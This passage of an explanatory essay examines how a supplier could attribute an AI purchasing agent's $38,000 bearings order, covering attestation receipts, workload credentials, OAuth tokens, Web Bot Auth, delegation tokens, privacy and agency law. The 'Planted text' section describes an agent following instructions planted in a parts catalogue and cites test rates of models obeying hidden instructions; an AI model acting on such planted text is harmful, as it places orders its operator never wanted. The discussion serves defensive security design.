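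Nguyen and Husain have also released software in which the calling agent sends the other organisation a signed report of its model, tools and prompt. This is closer to what the supplier needs, but the results come from the simulation, not this software. The released version also relies on reports from the caller's host.

The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks, but Nguyen and Husain inferred some of those values instead of measuring them. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, it rose from 40% to 80%. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and four of them were also being tested. The checks hardly affected normal work, which succeeded 91% of the time without ATI and 92% with it.

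ATI also keeps a signed log that links each action to an agent and a model. In a short test, it detected changes to existing entries but not the deletion of the newest ones. If the bearings order were the last entry, the manufacturer could delete it unnoticed.

### Between the model's reply and the order

The receipt ends with the model's reply, which the agent process then acts on. Suppose the model asked for 40 bearings, but a bug in the agent process changed the order to 400. A supplier that checks only the signatures won't notice, because the receipt and the agent's signature on the order are both genuine. Comparing the order with the reply would reveal the error.

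Comparing them is harder when the agent process fills in part of the order. The model may give a part number and a quantity, while the process adds the price, the delivery date and the account. The receipt is no evidence that the model chose those added details. The process can also hold back the model's reply, or ask again until it gets one that meets a rule in its code.

Several models may also share the decision. In Case A, the drawing-reader model might misread a dimension, and planner-v2, working correctly from that reading, would order 400 bearings of the wrong size. The planner's receipt would be accurate but would point an investigator to the wrong model. Each AIR receipt covers one inference, and AIR has no way to chain receipts. If the agent made 12 model calls before ordering, the manufacturer would have to save 12 receipts, along with the prompts and replies that show how each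 call led to the next.

#### Measuring the agent process too

The manufacturer could also run the agent process in a confidential virtual machine. The measured program would accept a reply only if it came with a valid receipt, copy the order from the reply unchanged, and sign the result with a key from its own attestation report. Reddy and Ritz's header could carry that evidence to the supplier.

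An auditor could then read the program to see how it turns the model's reply into an order and whether, for example, it switches to another model when planner-v2 is busy. The supplier could rely on the program to have copied the order correctly, so it would no longer need to see the model's full reply. If the measured files included the system prompt, the report would cover that too.

The measured program would also help in Case B. It could record that the reply arrived over an encrypted connection to the developer's web address, so the manufacturer couldn't invent a reply. The supplier would still have to trust the developer about which weights produced it.

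The drawback is maintenance, because companies change their agents often, and each change needs a new reference value and perhaps a new audit. An inference server, by comparison, may run the same software for weeks. If the program can download plug-ins or run scripts that the model writes, the launch measurement doesn't cover that code. The stock system and other tools also remain outside the protected machine, so a wrong stock figure could still lead to a wrong order.

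### Planted text

Even a perfect chain wouldn't show that the manufacturer wanted the bearings. If the agent had followed an instruction planted in the parts catalogue, every check in the supplier's table would still pass.

People have the same weakness. A purchasing manager who believes a fraudster's phone call can place a bad order after a genuine login with a security key. Authentication identifies the party that acts but doesn't test its reasons for acting. This explains why ATI's checks made almost no difference to whether models followed hidden instructions in Nguyen and Husain's tests. Resistance depended on the model, and two of the five never resisted while another did so 93% of the time.

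The manufacturer can also steer its own agent. An employee could write a prompt that tells planner-v2 to order exactly 400 bearings and 300 seals, and the model would probably comply. The receipt would then show that the model wrote the order, although the employee decided what to order.

To distinguish these cases, an investigator has to read the prompt, and the hash in the receipt can't restore a prompt that nobody saved.

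## Tying the action to an operator

Hardware alone doesn't establish which company ran the agent. Suppose a competitor of the pump manufacturer rents the same kind of confidential virtual machine and starts the same image with planner-v2. Both machines produce the same launch measurement, because it covers the software and the weights but not the customer. The chip's identifier doesn't identify the customer either, since the chip belongs to the cloud company. Intel's and AMD's reports have a field for an owner's identifier or key, but someone still has to confirm whose it is.

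The supplier therefore needs separate evidence that leads from the key on the order to a company it can invoice.

### Who might answer for the order

| Party | In the bearings order | Who might need to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The developer of planner-v2 | The manufacturer, if a fault in the model caused the order |
| Host | The cloud company | An investigator who needs its logs |
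| Company that deploys the agent | The pump manufacturer | The supplier, to collect the $38,000 |
| Employee who started the agent | The purchasing manager or an engineer | The manufacturer, for its own investigation |
| Customer the agent serves | The manufacturer again | The supplier, if another company runs the agent |

The last row matters if the manufacturer hires a purchasing service that runs agents for 200 factories. The service is then the operator, but the manufacturer gets the bearings and may owe the payment. The supplier needs both names, and the contracts between the three companies determine who pays.

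Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, but notes that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A supplier needs the operator's name if it ships $38,000 of parts on credit, but may not need it if it takes payment in advance.

### Names that a company gives its own software

The trust domain in the agent's SPIFFE identifier, "pumps.example", names the issuing authority. It looks like a web domain, but SPIFFE has no central registry, so the manufacturer chooses it. The supplier can link the name to a company only because the two companies exchanged keys when the manufacturer opened its account.

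A supplier with many customers must also stop each certificate authority from vouching for another organisation's agents. Nguyen and Husain simulated this with a separate certificate authority for each organisation. With no defences, 75% of attacks using a certificate from the wrong organisation's authority failed, because the models happened to refuse. Once a checkpoint compared the issuer with the organisation named in the certificate, all of these attacks failed.

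#### The trustworthy workload identity profile

Novak and Birkholz (2026), in *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads*, describe how a program's owner can decide which attested software receives its credential. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer chooses the agent's identity and works out the attestation result that its approved software should produce.
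2. A key store, such as an HSM, creates a signing key and encrypts it with a second key. It releases the second key only to a machine with the expected attestation result, and nobody can change that rule later.
3. A credential authority signs a credential that links the chosen identity to the signing key.
4. The agent's machine receives the credential and the encrypted signing key, and sends evidence about itself to a verifier.
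5. If the result matches, the key store sends the second key in a form that only this machine can read. The machine then decrypts the signing key in protected memory.

The competitor can run the same software, but it doesn't have the manufacturer's encrypted signing key. If it got a copy of the key, its identical machine might pass the check in step 5 and sign orders in the manufacturer's name. The manufacturer could prevent this by putting its own public key in the measured configuration and having the software accept only instructions signed with the matching private key.

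The profile is for replicas, which all share one signing key. Novak and Birkholz call the danger "break-one-break-all", because a leak from one replica compromises the rest. They suggest a separate key for each group of replicas, such as those in one part of a cloud region. The profile excludes longer-lived programs that create their own keys, so it may not suit a purchasing agent that runs for months.

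### The parties in an OAuth token

Suppose the purchasing manager has authorised the agent, and the agent has a sub-agent submit the order. The access token might contain:

```
iss         https://login.pumps.example
aud         https://orders.supplier.example
sub         manager-71
client_id   parts-buyer
act
  sub       order-placer
scope       orders.create
exp         02:20
```

The "client_id" field identifies the agent that requested the token, and "sub" identifies the person or system it represents. Kasselman and colleagues require the supplier to use both when deciding whether to accept a request. The "act" field, from the 2020 standard OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, identifies the party now acting for the manager. It can also list earlier actors, but under the standard they are background information and not a basis for granting access.

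None of these fields names a registered company. The supplier can identify the company from "iss", the server that issued the token, if it has recorded that this server belongs to the manufacturer. The token may not name a person either, because an agent that obtains a token on its own behalf normally appears in "sub" itself.

Some operators let the agent reuse the manager's token. Otsuka and colleagues call this impersonation and argue that it destroys accountability. The supplier's log would show the manager placing an order at 2:14, and the agent wouldn't appear.

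Authority is harder to trace through longer chains of agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace it back to a person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that services check the whole chain and that no agent pass on more permission than it has. If the manager allowed the purchasing agent $5,000 per order, the agent could give its sub-agent no more than that, and a supplier that checked the chain would refuse the $38,000 order.

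### Signed web requests

The methods above assume that the supplier already knows the manufacturer. Web Bot Auth is for websites that receive requests from agents they have never dealt with. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) puts machines' share of requests at 57.4%, so websites have good reason to tell known senders from impostors.

The operator publishes its public keys at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The website then fetches the keys and checks the signature. If the operator replaces a key, the website still recognises the address.

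The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group published its first version of the protocol on September 1. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register "pumps-purchasing.example", publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures.

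Two details matter for the bearings order:

- At a minimum, the signature has to cover the website's host name or the full web address. The quantity is unprotected unless the agent also signs a hash of the order.
- The protocol has no way to revoke a key. If the supplier refreshes its saved copy of the manufacturer's keys once a day, a key that the manufacturer removes at 2:00 could still sign an order at 2:14.

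The signer may also be a platform that serves many customers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a category called signed agents. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, end users generally direct these agents, but the browsing platform signs their requests. The signature therefore identifies the platform, not the customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem as one of intermediaries hiding the user from the server.

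A Hashed User ID is a partial remedy. It lets a website act on one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). The supplier could use it to block one abusive account without blocking the whole platform, but couldn't use it to invoice the account holder. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which signers publish their identity and purpose. The signers write these entries themselves, so the supplier would still have to verify them.

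### Registered companies and human sponsors

A legal-entity credential ties a key to a registered company. One example is the vLEI, a newer digital form of the Legal Entity Identifier, which is a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions. An issuer grants this signed credential after checking the company and the people who represent it.

The credential doesn't cover an agent by itself, so the company has to sign the agent's key. The supplier would then check three signatures:

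Sign(*sk*ᵢ, *company* ‖ *pk*꜀), Sign(*sk*꜀, *pk*ₐ ‖ *limits*) and Sign(*sk*ₐ, *order*),

where the private keys belong to the issuer, the company and the agent. The first signature links the manufacturer's legal name to its public key *pk*꜀, the second links that key to the agent's public key *pk*ₐ, and the third covers the bearings. The result depends on how carefully the issuer checked the company and on who inside the manufacturer can use *sk*꜀.

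SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST, recommends a similar arrangement. An agent's identity would include its owning organisation and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. The agent would keep this identity long-term and receive short-lived permissions for each task. SpruceID builds software for such credentials, so it would benefit if NIST agreed.

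The manufacturer's directory of user accounts can list a sponsor for each agent, an employee responsible for it. Microsoft's Entra directory supports this. The supplier normally can't see the entry, but the manufacturer could use it to find someone who knows why the agent was buying bearings.

A sponsor's name is useful only if someone keeps it current. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that most organisations can't say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, and that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At 80 to 1, a manufacturer with 500 employees would have 40,000 machine identities. If 50 managers shared them equally, each would be responsible for 800, and the manager responsible for the purchasing agent might not know it exists.

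### A signed delegation from a person

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed linking the person, the agent and the permission with three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** comes from an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities to other websites. "Sign in with Google" works this way.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
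- The **delegation token** contains the user's permission, with limits and an expiry time.

If *U* is the user's token and *A* the agent's, the delegation token includes

*D* = Sign(*sk*ᵤ, H(*U*) ‖ H(*A*) ‖ *limits* ‖ *expiry*),

where *sk*ᵤ is the user's private key. A thief can't attach the delegation to another agent, because that agent's token has a different hash. The supplier can also read the limits, which it couldn't do if the manager had only typed them into the agent's prompt.

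Managers don't usually write machine-readable rules, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate ordinary instructions. A manager might write "buy parts when stock is low, up to $5,000 an order", then review the rule the model produces. South and colleagues warn that the manager could overlook a mistake in the translation, and that planted text could lead the model to write a broader rule.

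The evidence about the person is only as good as the OpenID provider's checks. If the provider checked only an email address, the supplier wouldn't know whether the address's owner is authorised to commit the manufacturer to $38,000. South and colleagues allow for stronger identity checks and for accounts within an organisation, which would suit this order better.

Since 2025, other groups have separately developed parts of this idea. OIDC-A adds rules for chains of agents, and Kasselman and colleagues use existing OAuth fields instead of a new delegation token. Cloudflare's signed agents are in use, but their signatures don't show what the customer allowed. According to Flanagan, the IETF's November meeting included an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, so a common way to trace delegation will still take time to develop.

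### Borrowed keys and denied orders

All these credentials depend on enrolment. If a fraudster opens an account in the manufacturer's name and registers a key, the supplier's later checks will all succeed. The supplier can reduce this risk by looking up the company in an official register and confirming the key through a phone number it already has.

A genuine customer may also let others use its key. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it partly blamed on the availability of cheap open models and "illegal API resellers". A reseller can forward prompts from hundreds of customers through one account, so the model developer's log shows the account holder, not the person who wrote the prompt.

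In Case B, if the manufacturer had bought access from a reseller, the developer's log for 2:13 might list a company that knew nothing about the bearings. A non-exportable key wouldn't prevent this, because a reseller can forward requests without copying the key.

An operator can also deny an order by arguing that somebody else used its key. How convincing this is depends on who could have used it:

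| Key | Who else might have used it |
|---|---|
| API key that both companies store | Anyone who read either company's copy, including the supplier's own staff |
| Key shared by 20 replicas | An intruder on any of the 20 machines, or anyone who copied the key from one |
| Key in a virtual TPM | An intruder on that machine, or possibly the cloud company |
| Key in a physical TPM | An intruder or administrator on that machine |

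Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets in Web Bot Auth partly because either party that holds the secret could have produced the message. If the message is signed with a private key that only the manufacturer controls, the supplier could not have produced it.

Logs can narrow the list further. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident records that include at least the agent, the person it represents, the action, the decision and the time. If the order appears in the manufacturer's own log, the manufacturer will struggle to deny it. If it doesn't, a thief may have used the key elsewhere, or the log may be incomplete. The required fields don't include the model or its weights, so the manufacturer would have to add them or keep the signed receipts.

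Some agents provide none of this evidence. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) points out that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. Loosemore recommends checking the sender and also limiting the action, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation and a receipt. A supplier that confirmed every unusually large order with the customer would have caught this one whether a person, an agent or a thief had sent it.

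### The privacy cost of naming everyone

If a token names the purchasing manager, the supplier can see who buys what and when. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role instead of an individual. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal data as possible in tokens. One option is an opaque token, which the supplier can't read, so it has to query the authorization server about it.

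That protects the manager from the supplier but gives the server more information. South and colleagues raise the same concern about OpenID providers, which could track an agent across services and build a profile of its user. Using a different pseudonym for each service makes it harder for the services to combine their records, though the provider can still link the pseudonyms.

Flanagan points out that an agent's instructions can reveal more than its actions. The manufacturer has commercial secrets to protect. For example, if the manager's mandate includes a maximum price, a supplier that reads it has little reason to charge less.

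Cloudflare is working on anonymous credentials, which let a website limit or block a user without identifying or tracking them. They would suit a website that needs to prevent abuse, but the supplier still needs to know whom to invoice.

A compromise for the bearings order would be to name the company openly and hide the employee. The token could contain

*c* = H(*name* ‖ *ρ*),

where ρ is a long random number that the manufacturer keeps. In a dispute, the manufacturer reveals the name and ρ, and the supplier checks the hash. The manufacturer can't switch to another employee afterwards, and the supplier can't find the name by hashing a staff list. The manufacturer could still have entered the wrong name at the start.

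### What a court could conclude

South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, a doctrine of agency law under which acts can bind a company if a reasonable outsider would think the company had authorised them, even if it had not. The supplier could argue that the manufacturer created this impression by enrolling the agent's key. The manufacturer could reply that an order far larger than usual should have made the supplier suspicious.

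This doctrine may not apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the manufacturer may be more directly responsible, because its own tool placed the order.

A Canadian case supports the same conclusion. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, but the decision held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its own systems. Nobody disputed that the chatbot was Air Canada's, whereas the supplier would first have to prove that the order came from the manufacturer's agent.

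In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is relevant to that proof. Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person or company if it was their act, which can be shown in any way, including with evidence that a security procedure works well. Section 14 allows software to form a contract even if no individual knew about it at the time, so the order wouldn't be canceled just because the manager was asleep at 2:14.

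Under rules like these, each credential could support a different conclusion:

| Evidence | What a court or auditor could reasonably conclude | What the manufacturer could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Someone with a copy sent the order | Many people could have had a copy |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE credential with proof of possession | The sender controlled a key that the manufacturer's identity server had certified | An intruder used the key |
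| Credential under the trustworthy workload identity profile | The key store had released the key only to software the manufacturer approved | One of the replicas leaked the key |
| OAuth token | The authorization server recorded that the agent acted for the manager | The manager never agreed to this order |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The sender had a key from that web address | The address belongs to somebody else |
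| Legal-entity credential and the company's signature on the agent's key | The registered company authorised this key | The order exceeded the limits, or a thief used the key |
| Sponsor in the company directory | The company had assigned an employee to the agent | The entry was out of date |

The two companies can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on a procedure in advance, which the Act encourages. They might agree that the agent's signature binds the manufacturer for orders up to $5,000 until the manufacturer reports a stolen key, and that larger orders also need a manager's passkey signature. According to South and colleagues, if one party skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the Act may let the other avoid the consequences of that error. A supplier that shipped the bearings without asking for the manager's signature could lose its claim to the $38,000, even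 if it could prove which agent had placed the order.
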